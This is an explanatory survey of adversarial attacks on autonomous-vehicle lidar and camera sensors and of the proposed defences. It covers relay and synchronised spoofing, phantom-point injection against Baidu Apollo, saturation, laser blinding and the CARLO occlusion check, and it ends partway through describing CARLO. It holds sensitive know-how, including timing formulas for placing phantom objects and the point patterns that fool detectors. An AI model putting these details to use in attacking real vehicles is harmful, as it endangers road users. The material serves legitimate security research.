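# Adversarial attacks on lidar and optical flow in autonomous vehicles, and the defences against them

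## How lidar and optical flow measure the world, and what an attacker can change

A lidar (light detection and ranging) sensor fires laser pulses and computes distance from the time each echo takes to return. Optical flow is the estimated movement of every pixel between two consecutive camera images. Autonomous vehicles use lidar to locate objects and can use optical flow to estimate how those objects are moving. Both depend on light that reaches the vehicle from outside, and anyone near the road can add to that light or change what reflects it. An adversarial attack does this deliberately, for example by pointing a laser at the lidar or placing a printed pattern in view of the camera. Researchers showed the first laser attack on an automotive lidar in 2015, and many attacks and defences have followed.

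### Lidar: distance from time

The most common lidar today is the direct time-of-flight type. It sends out a short pulse of infrared light, the pulse strikes something, and part of the light comes back as an echo. Light travels at a known speed *c*, about 300,000 km per second, so the elapsed time Δt gives the distance *l*:

l = cΔt/2

The factor of two is there because the light covers the distance twice. Light reflected from a pedestrian 30 m away travels 60 m and returns after 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Each extra nanosecond adds 15 cm to the measured distance, so if a false pulse replaces the real echo and arrives 100 nanoseconds later, the pedestrian appears 15 m further away.

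Each pulse measures one distance, so the lidar fires in many directions to cover a scene and records the direction of each shot. Distance and direction together give a point in three dimensions, and the points from one scan form a point cloud. The Velodyne VLP-16, the spinning lidar used in most of the early attack research, stacks 16 lasers at different vertical angles and turns them through 360 degrees up to 20 times a second. Newer designs scan with a tiny moving mirror or light up the whole field of view with one flash, but, as *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) points out, they still fire a laser and receive its reflection.

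A lidar cannot tell from a plain echo which pulse produced it. *Illusion and Dazzle*, an early study of attacks on the VLP-16 by Shin, Kim and colleagues, explains how lidars deal with this. After each pulse, the receiver accepts echoes for a fixed receiving time and attributes them all to that pulse, then ignores everything during a dead time. The receiving time is the time light takes to travel to the lidar's maximum range and back, which for a range of 100 m is 2 × 100 m ÷ (3 × 10⁸ m/s) = 667 nanoseconds. An attack pulse has no effect unless it arrives during the receiving time.

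An attacker is also limited in space, because the lidar accepts light only from a narrow angle at any moment. At 20 revolutions, or 7,200 degrees, per second, the lidar turns only 0.0048 degrees in the 667 nanoseconds it waits for its most distant echo. In principle its receiving angle could be that narrow, which would leave an attacker almost nothing to aim at. Shin and colleagues estimated from their measurements that the VLP-16's actual receiving angle is about 2 degrees, some 400 times the minimum. Engineers cannot simply narrow it, because a narrower angle reduces sensitivity. Light from a single roadside lamp or laser can therefore corrupt a fan-shaped slice of the scene, but not all of it.

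Several echoes can also arrive within one window, as when a pulse clips a post and carries on to the wall behind. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) compared commercial spinning lidars in *You Can't See Me* and found that all of them keep only the strongest echo by default, on the assumption that strong echoes come from nearby objects, which matter most. Many can report the last echo instead, or two at once. Ouster's current manual page, *Return Order*, describes a similar default, in which the sensor detects two returns per beam and lists the stronger one first unless the user asks for the nearest or the farthest. An attacker can exploit the preference for strong echoes by sending a false pulse bright enough to displace the real one.

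Another filter discards points very close to the sensor, where measurements are unreliable. The VLP-16 discards everything within 40 cm of its housing, and Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, discards the same sensor's points out to 90 cm.

None of these rules checks where the light came from. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* that a conventional lidar cannot distinguish a legitimate echo from any other light that arrives in the window. Some newer lidars make forgery harder. Timing randomization varies the interval between pulses so that outsiders cannot predict them, and pulse fingerprinting gives the pulses a pattern and rejects echoes that lack it. Manufacturers added such features largely to stop lidars on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other, so their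 use does not show how well they resist deliberate attacks.

### Optical flow: motion from brightness

A camera has no pulse to time. It records brightness, and an algorithm has to infer motion from the way brightness changes between two frames. The classical starting point is brightness constancy, the assumption that a point on an object looks equally bright in both frames and has merely moved. If *I* is the brightness at pixel (x, y) and the point moves by (Δx, Δy), then for small movements

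∂I/∂x · Δx + ∂I/∂y · Δy + ∂I/∂t = 0

The three derivatives are computed directly from the images: how brightness changes to the right, how it changes downward, and how it changes at that pixel from one frame to the next. Suppose brightness rises by 10 levels per pixel to the right, does not vary vertically, and drops by 20 levels between frames. The equation then gives Δx = 2, a movement of two pixels to the right.

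The equation gives no value for Δy. It has two unknowns, and in this example the vertical term is zero. Similarly, when a long vertical edge slides diagonally behind a small hole, a viewer sees only the sideways part of the movement. This is called the aperture problem. Repeating patterns make it worse because many different displacements match equally well. For example, a striped surface that shifts by exactly one stripe period looks as if it had not moved.

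Every method therefore needs some extra assumption. Berthold Horn and Brian Schunck looked for the flow field that fits the brightness equation while varying smoothly across the image; Bruce Lucas and Takeo Kanade assumed that the pixels in a small neighbourhood move together. Newer methods learn from examples and use a different definition of flow. *Freespace Optical Flow Modeling for Automated Driving* (2023) notes that traditional algorithms define flow through the change of image brightness over time, while the datasets used to train neural networks define it as the displacement of corresponding pixels. The two definitions differ when, for example, a lamp on a parked car switches on, because the brightness changes but nothing moves.

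Three families of optical flow networks recur in the attack literature. FlowNet (2015) has two versions. FlowNetS passes both images through one encoder-decoder network, which compresses them and then expands the result into a flow field. FlowNetC first computes features (numerical descriptions of small image regions) for each image separately, then uses a correlation layer to score how well regions of the first image match regions of the second. PWC-Net (2018) estimates motion at low resolution, shifts the second image's features by that estimate, and estimates the remaining motion at the next resolution up. It repeats this at each higher resolution. RAFT (2020) scores how well every pixel of one image matches every pixel of the other and stores the scores at several scales. It then refines its flow estimate in small steps, looking up the stored scores at each one.

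The aperture problem still affects these networks. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021) compared the networks' receptive fields, meaning how much of the image can influence one feature, at the point where each network first matches the two frames. They argue that FlowNetC is so easy to mislead with a printed patch because its receptive field is small.

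| Network | Receptive field before correlation (pixels) | Endpoint error without attack, KITTI 2015 (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 31 × 31 | 11.50 |
| PWC-Net | 631 × 631 | 12.55 |
| RAFT | 106 × 106 | 5.86 |

KITTI is a set of recordings from real streets. Endpoint error, in the last column, is the standard measure of accuracy. For one pixel, it is the straight-line distance between the estimated flow vector (u, v) and the correct one (u*, v*), √((u − u*)² + (v − v*)²), and it is usually averaged over the image. A low average can conceal a large error in a small area. If the flow is wrong by 30 pixels on a pedestrian who fills 1% of the image and perfect elsewhere, the average endpoint error is 0.3 pixels.

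### What the vehicle does with the measurements

*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of 53 papers on the security of AI in driving systems, describes how these systems usually divide their tasks. Perception finds and follows the objects around the car. It uses a detector, a model that turns the sensor data from each scan into labelled boxes around vehicles, pedestrians and other objects, and a tracker, which joins the boxes into paths over time. Localization works out where the car is, prediction estimates where those objects will go, and planning decides whether to cruise, stop or change lane.

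Lidar feeds object detection and localization directly. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a central source of three-dimensional geometry, alongside cameras, radar and maps. A detector can mistake a false cluster of points for an object and draw a box around it, which may make the car brake if the box is in its path. If the points from a real pedestrian vanish, the car may not brake. For localization, many systems use SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), which matches each lidar scan against earlier ones to compute the vehicle's movement while building a map. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) showed that injected points can make the computed position drift.

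Optical flow has just as many possible uses. *Optical Flow for Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Kerofsky and Yogamani, 2023) names object tracking, separating moving from stationary things, SLAM, and visual odometry, which estimates the car's own motion from its camera images. How far cars on the road depend on any of this is harder to establish than the attack papers suggest. The research group Autonomous Vision states in a blog post that self-driving cars use optical-flow networks to estimate the motion of objects, but names no car. *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites *Optical Flow based Visual Potential Field for Autonomous Driving* (Capito and colleagues, 2020) as its example of a vehicle guided by flow. That is a research system, and its developers listed a trial in a drive-by-wire vehicle as future work.

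The better evidence that vehicles use optical flow comes from chips. Texas Instruments (2021) describes a processor for driver assistance and robotics with a dedicated optical-flow engine, and uses the engine to map which space around a vehicle is occupied. A later Texas Instruments manual (2024), for another group of chips that includes automotive versions, lists the purposes of such an engine as recovering the scene's 3D structure, picking out moving objects and determining their relative speed and direction. A manufacturer is unlikely to build this hardware into a chip without expecting customers for it, so some driver-assistance systems very probably compute flow. But neither document links optical flow to braking in a named production car.

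Optical flow can also fail without an attacker, which is a reason to doubt that a sensible designer would rely on it alone. When Shen, Kerofsky and Yogamani ran a standard RAFT model on simulated images from fisheye cameras, the kind that carmakers fit for parking, its endpoint error was 5.12 pixels, against 1.48 after training that included such images. RAFT also failed badly when a pedestrian stepped out of the dark into the headlights. An attack that ruins optical flow therefore damages one input, probably one of several, and does not necessarily cause a crash.

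### Who the attacker is

In nearly all of this research, the attacker is an outsider who does not open the car, touch its software or join its network. Sato and colleagues place the attack device in a vehicle ahead or in the next lane, or at the roadside. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), which studies malware planted inside the lidar, notes that an outsider has to keep the attack going over a physical channel, which limits how long it can last and how many vehicles it can reach.

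An outside attacker can spoof a lidar, which means feeding it a false signal that it registers as genuine, in two ways. An injection attack adds false points so that a phantom object appears, and a removal attack suppresses genuine points so that a real object disappears. Saturation is a cruder method. Above a certain light level, more light no longer changes a sensor's reading, so a strong steady beam can mask the genuine echoes. Shin and colleagues judged saturation easy for a vehicle to detect but impossible to prevent. To attack optical flow, the attacker puts something in the camera's view, such as a patterned surface or a flickering lamp, and tries to make the estimated motion wrong or make it vanish.

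The terms "white-box" and "black-box" mean different things in different papers. Most often they describe the attacker's access to the victim model. A white-box attack is computed with full access to the detector or flow network, including its gradients (which show how each small change of the input alters the output), while a black-box attack is computed without knowledge of the internals, though it may still query the outputs. Sato and colleagues apply the terms to the lidar instead. They call an attack white-box if it synchronizes its pulses with the lidar's, since the attacker must know the firing pattern in advance. Zhang and colleagues call much the same synchronized injection black-box, since the attacker never sees the detector. Attackers also differ in what they know about the defence. Nonaka and colleagues assume an attacker who may know how their defence works but cannot predict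 the random values it picks for each shot, which makes for a much harder test than assuming an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

Researchers also differ in where they run the attack. In a digital test, they edit recorded images or point clouds. In a physical test, real light enters a real sensor. A digital attack can be far from practical on the road. Schrodi and colleagues showed that small changes spread over whole images can steer a flow network to any output the attacker chooses, but this requires access to the input images and the model's weights, which a roadside attacker does not have. Many studies combine the two approaches by measuring what an attack can do to a real lidar, then simulating that capability on recorded drives.

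### Why success rates do not line up

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, and each study defines that goal for itself. In their trials on a moving vehicle, Cao and colleagues count an attempt as successful if it removes 90% of an obstacle's points. Zhang and colleagues count an injection as successful if the detector draws a box that overlaps the phantom's box by at least 0.7, and a removal as successful if no box overlaps the real object's box by that much. Overlap is the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together.

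That second definition favours the attacker. If the detector draws a box of exactly the right size for a 4.5 m long car but places it 80 cm too far back, the overlap falls just below 0.7 and the car counts as hidden, although any reasonable planner would still brake for it. The formula also counts cars that the detector would have missed without an attack. A 60% removal rate under this rule therefore measures something different from a 60% rate under a rule about vanished points.

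An attack's measured effect depends on the equipment and data as much as on definitions. When Sato and colleagues fired rapid, unsynchronized pulses at several newer lidars, they injected 28 false points into one lidar's scan and more than 19,000 into another's. They also found that the robustness of a single detector design changed considerably with its training data. In optical flow, error varies with the test images even without an attack. The same RAFT model has an error of 5.12 pixels on fisheye images and 1.94 pixels on the cleaner version of Sintel, a standard test set made from an animated film. An attack that adds three pixels of error would more than double the Sintel error but raise the fisheye error by only about 59%.

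The largest gap is between fooling a component and endangering a car. A tracker may keep following an object through a few missed detections, and a missed object far ahead may be detected again while there is still time to stop. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that some attacks which hide objects from a model have no effect on the driving system, and that researchers have hardly studied why. Shen, Wang and colleagues found that the work they reviewed generally lacked whole-system tests. They call this lack especially critical because a better attack on a component may have no effect on the car. They add that even whole-system results are comparable only if the scenario and the metric are the same. When they attacked stop-sign detection in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, the component's results often contradicted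 what the car did.

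## The first light attacks on a lidar and a driving camera, 2015 and 2017

The first published light attacks on driving sensors took place on laboratory benches. In *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015), Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues tested the ibeo LUX 3, an automotive lidar, and the Mobileye C2-270, a windscreen camera that warns drivers of collisions and lane departures. They treated both devices as black boxes and put the cost of their attack hardware at under $60, although some of the lidar tests also needed laboratory pulse generators. The phantom objects created by their lidar attack always appeared further away than the attacker, which was a serious weakness. Two years later, Shin and colleagues removed that limit on another lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16.

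### Copies of a wall

The LUX 3 scans four layers across a 110-degree field of view, has a range of up to 200 m and can report up to three echoes per pulse. In the experiments it faced a wall one metre away. The simplest attack was a relay, in which a light detector picked up the lidar's pulse and immediately triggered a laser to send one back. The lidar then reported echoes at 20 m and 50 m as well as the wall. Its pulses carried no code that it could have used to detect the copies.

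The detector worked behind the lidar as well as in front of it, because it could pick up laser light that had bounced off the surroundings. Petit and colleagues therefore thought a relay attack was most likely at the roadside, where an attacker could catch one vehicle's pulses and send them to another.

An adjustable delay controlled where the phantom appeared. The false pulse had to reach the lidar within its receiving time of 1.33 microseconds. One false pulse per trigger produced a copy of the wall at about 50 m, and several produced copies at 40, 50 and 70 m. The real wall stayed in the data because its echo came back first, and the lidar recorded the copies as second and third echoes. Software that used only the first echo from each direction would have ignored the copies in this room. On an open road, with nothing nearby to reflect the lidar's own pulse, the false echo could arrive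 first.

The LUX 3 also has tracking software that groups points into objects, classifies them and gives each one an identity number. It classified the phantom walls as "unknown big" and sometimes as a car, but it could not keep track of them. One phantom wall's identity number changed from 21 to 65 to 242 in 0.46 seconds, so the software was treating it as a new object each time. A planner that waits for an object to persist might never react to such a wall, while one that brakes for anything large in its lane would. Petit and colleagues had no access to a complete vehicle, so they could not find out which would happen.

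They could also make phantoms reverse direction from one frame to the next by changing the delay. Because the tracker follows at most 65 objects, they warned that too many phantoms could keep it from tracking real ones. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant who had seen Petit present the work, considered this the most serious of the problems it raised. In Robohub's *Tricking LIDAR and robocars* (2015), he argued that phantoms would mostly cause needless braking, which anyone can already cause by throwing a ball onto the road, whereas a car might hit an object that its tracker had dropped. He added that most self-driving cars did not use the lidar manufacturer's tracking software, and that any such software should report when it reaches its limit.

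None of the phantoms came closer than 20 m. Petit and colleagues blamed a delay of 64 nanoseconds in their cables and circuits, which they equated with 20 m. That is wrong by a factor of about two:

l = cΔt/2 = (3 × 10⁸ m/s × 64 × 10⁻⁹ s)/2 = 9.6 m

Light covers 19.2 m in 64 nanoseconds, so they probably forgot to halve the distance for the round trip. If the nearest phantom did appear at 20 m, the total delay must have been about 130 nanoseconds. Faster circuits would shorten this delay, but even a perfect relay cannot return a pulse before receiving it.

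### Phantoms closer than the attacker

Suppose the attacker stands 12 m from the lidar. The lidar's pulse takes 40 nanoseconds to reach the attacker, and the reply takes another 40 to return. If the attacker replies instantly, the lidar computes a distance of 12 m, and any delay pushes the point further away. In general, with the attacker at distance lₛ and the phantom at distance l, the necessary delay is

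d = 2(l − lₛ)/c

A phantom at 30 m requires the attacker to fire 120 nanoseconds after the lidar's pulse arrives, but a phantom at 7 m requires firing 33 nanoseconds before it arrives. A simple relay cannot do that, so it can place points only behind the attacker. Shin and colleagues considered this a critical weakness, because the attacker would then be the most threatening object in front of the victim.

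They solved this by responding to a later pulse than the one they had received. The VLP-16 moves to its next horizontal direction at a constant interval T of about 55.3 microseconds, so an attacker who receives one pulse can predict when the next ones will come. If the attacker waits for n intervals, the delay becomes nT + d. For the phantom at 7 m and n = 1, that is 55.3 microseconds minus 33 nanoseconds, which is positive and easy to produce. The attacker can receive a pulse this early because the laser beam spreads as it travels, so some of its light reaches the attacker's detector a few shots before the lidar points straight at it. The delay in the attacker's own circuits no longer matters much, since it is constant and can be measured beforehand and allowed for.

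Shin and colleagues placed their equipment 12 m from the lidar and injected points that appeared between the two. They never injected more than ten at once, however long they fired. The ten points lay in one horizontal row spanning 2.0 degrees. The lidar measured every 0.1 degrees, so the row had room for 20 points, but the attack laser could fire only fast enough to respond to every second pulse.

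At 55 m, 2.0 degrees spans 1.9 m, about the width of a car. Shin and colleagues chose 55 m because British government figures give it as the braking distance from 60 mph. They argued that a vehicle at that speed would have to brake at once, with no time to check whether the points were real. This assumes that the vehicle would take ten points in a row for an obstacle, which they could not test because Velodyne supplies no recognition software with its lidars. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) later added Shin's recorded false points to real street scans and ran the scans through Baidu's Apollo, which detected no obstacle.

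The number of false points depends on the lidar's receiving angle. The theoretical minimum of 0.0048 degrees is less than a twentieth of the step between neighbouring shots, so a lidar built to that limit would accept light from a single attack laser for at most one shot per layer in each turn. Shin and colleagues inferred an angle of 2.0 degrees from their ten points, but a steady light produced false points across 20 degrees on the same lidar, so the angle is not a fixed property of the sensor. They suggested that the two beams' different strengths and widths might explain the discrepancy. The LUX 3 apparently accepts light from an even wider angle, because Petit's phantoms spanned about 30 degrees.

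### Blinding a lidar

A saturation attack needs no timing. Shin and colleagues pointed a steady infrared light at the VLP-16 in a basement room, where any point outside the walls had to be false. A weak light produced false points at random distances in the direction of the lamp. The researchers suspect the light raised the background level almost to the threshold at which the lidar registers an echo, so ordinary fluctuations were enough to cross it. A strong light erased a whole sector of the scan, including a metal plate about 40 cm square that had been clearly visible.

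An empty sector is dangerous because a lidar also receives no echo from open sky or from objects beyond its range. As Petit and colleagues observed, it treats a missing echo as empty space. Shin and colleagues found no function in the VLP-16 that would warn of saturation. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, traces the later high-frequency removal attack to this experiment; the later attack uses rapid pulses instead of a steady beam.

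The VLP-16's curved glass housing might let an attacker driving slightly ahead in a neighbouring lane put false points directly in front of the victim. The lidar accepts light from only a few degrees around the direction it faces, which should normally prevent this. But when Shin and colleagues shone a strong light at the glass from an oblique angle, false points appeared in a direction where there was no light source. The glass probably bends or reflects some of the light so that it enters the receiver while the receiver faces elsewhere. They could not take the sensor apart to confirm this, but they showed separately that curved glass can redirect oblique light in this way.

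These were the random points that saturation produces, with no chosen shape. Shin and colleagues expected timed pulses to work through the glass too, but had no pulsed laser strong enough to test this. The Register's *Researchers blind autonomous cars by tricking LIDAR* (2017) nevertheless reported that an attacker could use the glass to shift the direction of a forged point cloud, which had not been tested.

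### Blinding a camera

A camera adapts to bright light by shortening its exposure and reducing its amplification. Once it can't reduce them any further, the image washes out. Petit and colleagues tested two attacks on the Mobileye camera. One used a steady light too bright for the camera to adjust to, and the other used a sudden light that made the image useless until the camera adapted.

In the steady-light tests, a cheap red laser hid part of the scene equally well in a dark or lit room. Infrared lamps had a strong effect in the dark and very little in a lit room. In the sudden-light tests, Petit and colleagues placed a black curtain behind the lamp to make the camera as sensitive as possible, then timed how long the image stayed disturbed. The table gives these times in seconds, first for a dark room and then for a lit one. A dash means they listed no time.

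| Light source | 50 cm | 100 cm | 150 cm | 200 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Array of infrared LEDs | 5.30 / 6.00 | 5.47 / 3.17 | 1.67 / 4.33 | 4.67 / 1.33 |
| Single infrared LED | 4.67 / 5.50 | 2.97 / 1.67 | – / 2.67 | 4.30 / 5.00 |
| White LED | 1.67 / 0.37 | 1.33 / 0.40 | 0.43 / 0.73 | 0.77 / 0.37 |
| Ultraviolet LED | 0.67 / 0.97 | 0.63 / – | – / – | – / – |
| Red laser | no recovery | no recovery | – | – |

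Petit and colleagues describe only one run in detail, the infrared array at 50 cm in the dark. They left the lamp on for about five seconds, and the camera recovered 0.3 seconds after they switched it off, so the lamp was on for nearly all of the 5.30 seconds. The times also vary erratically with distance, which suggests that the measurement was not very repeatable. "No recovery" means that the camera never adapted to the laser beam, and does not by itself imply permanent damage.

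The laser result is better supported. Stottelaar concluded in a thesis on the same experiments, *Practical cyber-attacks on autonomous vehicles* (2015), that cheap infrared lamps disturb the camera but cannot blind it, whereas a cheap visible laser can. Yan, Xu and Liu found much the same with another vehicle camera in *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). A laser blinded the camera completely for about three seconds, and a few seconds of exposure from within half a metre left permanent marks on the image sensor. An infrared LED had no effect, probably because a filter in the camera blocked its light.

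Petit and colleagues also checked whether blinding the Mobileye camera disabled its warnings. They showed it dashcam footage on a tablet while a simulator reported a speed of 130 km/h. The camera's display normally indicated the vehicle ahead, but it went blank when the laser was on. On a road, the attacker would have to keep a beam about 1.5 mm wide on a lens about 5 mm across, which the researchers thought would require an automatic aiming device.

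### What the two groups proposed as defences

Both groups proposed defences, but neither built or tested one. Their first suggestion was redundancy. If a car had several cameras with overlapping views, an attacker would have to blind them all at once, which a thin laser beam cannot do, though a purpose-built dazzler with a beam up to 12 cm wide might. For lidar, Petit and colleagues suggested adding sensors at other wavelengths, which would require more hardware and, for some wavelengths, reduce range. They also suggested that cars compare their measurements by radio, but a neighbouring car could then send false ones.

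Shin and colleagues doubted that redundancy would help much. It raises the cost, an attacker can blind several lidars together, and a phantom in a zone that only one lidar covers can't be checked against another. They also doubted that adding other types of sensor would be enough, because researchers had attacked those too. Yan and colleagues, for example, had jammed the radar of a stationary Tesla Model S, making the object in front of it vanish from the dashboard. But redundancy probably helps more than Shin and colleagues allowed, because making a lidar, a radar and a camera on a moving car all detect the same false scene is much harder than blinding sensors one at a time on a bench.

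For cameras, Petit and colleagues also proposed an infrared filter and lenses that darken in strong light. The filter has to come off at night if the camera uses infrared then, and an attacker can make an automatic filter switch on and off repeatedly.

Shin and colleagues proposed narrowing the lidar's receiving angle, which would shrink the sector blinded by saturation and reduce the number of phantom points. But an angle of 0.0048 degrees is impractical, because narrowing the angle reduces sensitivity and engineers need some margin. Petit and colleagues proposed shortening the receiving time. Halving it on the LUX 3 would also halve the range, to 100 m, and would do little against an attacker who drives just ahead of the victim. Measuring each direction several times and discarding inconsistent distances would remove randomly timed pulses but not synchronized ones, and four measurements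 per direction would cut the scan rate from 50 to 12.5 per second.

Randomizing the time between pulses addresses the cause of the closer false points, because the attacker can no longer predict the next pulse and fire ahead of it. Petit and colleagues worried about doing this on a rotating lidar, which needs a constant speed and the exact angle of each shot. Shin and colleagues answered that the lidar can keep turning steadily while its electronics slightly vary the interval between pulses. They considered this the most cost-effective protection against multiple or closer false points.

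The timing has to vary by about 100 nanoseconds, though, to scatter a phantom car's points over 15 m. Templeton had predicted that a few nanoseconds would turn any phantom into a cloud of noise, but three nanoseconds move a point by only 45 cm, and a car blurred by that much would still look solid. In 2026, Nagata and colleagues still regarded timing randomization as effective against injected points. They suggested relays as a way around it, since a relay reacts to each pulse and doesn't need to predict the next.

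Petit and colleagues also proposed skipping some pulses. If the lidar skips a pulse and an echo arrives anyway, the echo is probably false. At 50 scans per second, a few missing points would barely reduce resolution. The check would catch an attacker who fires on a predicted schedule, but not a simple relay, which sends nothing when it receives no pulse. In *Sampling Race*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) completely bypassed PyCRA, a similar scheme for sensors in general, on a medical drop counter with a cheap microcontroller. In the 2017 lidar paper, Shin and colleagues added that PyCRA assumes a fixed path between transmitter and receiver, whereas a lidar's light can return from objects anywhere.

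The most thorough proposal was to vary the waveform, a form of pulse fingerprinting with a new random pattern each time. An attacker cannot copy a pattern before receiving it, so they cannot create phantoms closer to the lidar than they are. Shin and colleagues conceded that phantoms further away remain possible, because the attacker can record the pattern and send it back late, and this problem is still unsolved. In 2026 Nonaka and colleagues designed a lidar chip around pairs of pulses whose spacing and relative brightness change at random. When they applied the brightness check to recorded data from a prototype under attack, it preserved 73% of the points, whereas none survived without it. They tested it only against a flood of rapid pulses, and they state that stopping relays of the lidar's own pulses would require additional defences.

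No pattern helps against saturation, so the remaining defence is an alarm. It could detect the abrupt change in point density that *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* describes as typical of blinding. Shin and colleagues suggested that the vehicle could then disregard the blinded direction, slow down and move to the roadside. They admitted that it could not continue its journey while the attack lasted, and that pulling over on a crowded road might be more dangerous than the attack. Petit and colleagues list forcing a car to stop on the shoulder among the likely motives, so this response would give some attackers what they want.

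## Phantom vehicles made of 60 points, and defences based on occlusion

The false points that Shin and colleagues recorded in 2017 did not fool Apollo's detector. In their 2019 study, Cao and colleagues therefore improved the attack until it produced about 100 false points on a VLP-16, about 60 of them reliably. Apollo still detected no obstacle, even when they tried 100 directions around the car, or 100 random shapes of 160 points each, 4 to 6 m away.

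Cao and colleagues' laser could cover only 8 degrees. A real car a few metres ahead fills a wider angle and returns many more points than the laser could fake, so they searched for smaller patterns that Apollo's neural network would still mistake for a car.

### Computing where the points should go

Apollo's software divides the road, as viewed from above, into a grid of 512 × 512 cells and describes each cell with eight numbers, such as how many points it contains and their greatest and average height. The network receives these numbers instead of the points themselves. For each cell it estimates "objectness", the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle, and "positiveness", a confidence score for the detection. Apollo groups cells whose objectness exceeds 0.5 and keeps the groups whose average positiveness exceeds 0.1.

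Cao and colleagues assumed white-box access to all of this. They started from false points recorded on a real lidar and allowed themselves only changes that an attacker with a laser could make. They could rotate the whole pattern around the lidar by an angle θ, move it nearer or further by a distance τ, and stretch its height by a factor s. They then searched for the values that minimize

L(θ, τ, s) = Σ (1 − positiveness × objectness) · M

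The sum runs over all cells. The weight M is highest where the attacker wants the phantom and decreases away from that spot, so L falls as the network outputs a higher confidence that an obstacle is there.

The usual way to minimize such a function, following its gradient downhill in small steps, often got stuck because L is bumpy at a small scale and nearly flat at a large one. Cao and colleagues therefore started the search from many combinations of angle and distance. They tested the attack on 300 scans from a 30-second drive in Sunnyvale, California, with the phantom 2 to 8 m ahead. The extra starting positions raised the average success rate across patterns of 20, 40 and 60 points from 18.9% to 43.3%. With 60 points, the rate reached about 75%. The project's website, *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based AV Perception*, reports a rise from 30% to 75%, which probably refers to 60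 points alone.

The attack worked partly because Apollo's grid discards much of the information about height, so Apollo grouped reflections from the road with the false points. The attacker had injected only 20 of the 283 points in one successful phantom, and the rest were road reflections. Cao and colleagues suggested filtering out these reflections before building the grid.

Patterns computed for one scan also worked on later ones. With 60 points, the success rate stayed above 75% on average over the next 15 scans, or about 1.5 seconds. When Cao and colleagues fed attacked scans to Apollo's simulator, a car travelling at 43 km/h stopped within one second. A car waiting at a red light did not move when the light turned green, because Apollo needs 15 m of room to plan a way around a stationary obstacle. The simulator doesn't model physics, so the car follows the planner's commands exactly.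 Stopping from 43 km/h in one second requires a deceleration of 12 m/s², more than most road cars can manage. The test therefore shows that the planner commanded a stop, but doesn't show realistic braking. No one had yet aimed the laser at a moving car.

### Why a detector accepts 60 points as a car

A real car 5 to 8 m ahead returns about 2,000 points. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) investigated why a detector could mistake 60 points for a car, and whether other detectors had the same weakness. They studied a newer Apollo model, PointPillars, which sorts points into vertical columns, and PointRCNN, which works on individual points. Of 20 computed patterns that fooled the newer Apollo model, none fooled PointPillars or PointRCNN.

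But real cars can also return very few points. A lidar fires at fixed angular steps, so the number of beams that hit a car falls with the square of its distance. *Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) reports that cars in KITTI have an average of 2,040 points at 5 to 10 m and 73 at 35 to 40 m. The inverse-square rule predicts 2,040 × (7.5/37.5)² ≈ 82. A nearby car can be just as sparse if another vehicle hides most of it. A useful detector has to recognize both, so it learns to classify a few dozen points in the right arrangement as a car.

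Sun and colleagues suspected that detectors do not learn where such sparse cars can occur. They took 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI, moved each car's points to a spot 5 to 8 m ahead with nothing in front of it, and ran the three detectors again. All three still detected every car, and their confidence changed by less than 10% in nearly every case. The result was the same for 100 cars that were originally more than 30 m away.

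They offer two explanations. First, designers want a detector to recognize a car anywhere, so they make it insensitive to location. PointRCNN, for example, measures each candidate's points from the centre of its box. Second, the networks mainly combine information from neighbouring points. A truck that hides a car may be several metres in front of it, so the network classifies the car without using the truck's points.

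An attacker can therefore fool a detector without knowing its internals. Sun and colleagues collected 100 point patterns from partly hidden KITTI cars and made another 100 by simulating a lidar scan of a 3D car model. They inserted these patterns of up to 200 points into all of KITTI's roughly 15,000 scans. With 60 or more points, over 80% of attempts produced a phantom vehicle at the chosen spot on all three detectors. One pattern of 38 points, less than 5 degrees wide, fooled all three.

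Most of this testing was digital. Sun and colleagues produced only two of the patterns with a real laser, one of 47 points and one of 140, and inserted the recordings into the KITTI scans. The success rates were 88% on Apollo, 98% on PointPillars and 75% on PointRCNN. The 80% figure may also depend on the data. *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) found a success rate below 21% for phantoms with up to 64 points on nuScenes, a set of street recordings from a lidar with 32 lasers, half as many as KITTI's.

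Sun and colleagues added phantoms to the training scans to teach the detectors to ignore them, but this helped little. The attack's success rate fell from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN, but both detectors became more than 10% worse at finding the real cars that are hardest to see. This would be expected if a detector classifies a car's points without using their surroundings, because a phantom and a half-hidden car would then look alike.

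### CARLO: checking whether the car is solid

The lidar points around a phantom reveal that it isn't a real car. A solid car 6 m ahead stops all but a few of the about 2,000 beams that hit it, and those few pass through the windows. The lidar therefore gets almost no points from behind the car, and no beam crosses most of its interior. If a phantom consists of 60 points, about 1,940 beams pass through it and return from the road or from objects further away.

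Sun and colleagues built a defence on this, called CARLO, which runs after the detector and needs no retraining. It checks each box as follows:

1. CARLO collects all the beams directed at the box. Together they fill a wedge of space that widens with distance from the lidar.
2. It computes g, the share of all points in the wedge that lie behind the box. For the phantom above, g is at most 1,940/2,000, or 97%. For a real car with 100 beams passing through its windows, it would be 5%.
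3. If g is clearly low, CARLO keeps the box. If g is clearly high, it deletes the box.
4. In doubtful cases, it divides the wedge into cubes with 25 cm sides, follows each beam from the lidar to the point where it ended, and marks every cube on the way as free. It then computes f, the share of the box's cubes that are free.
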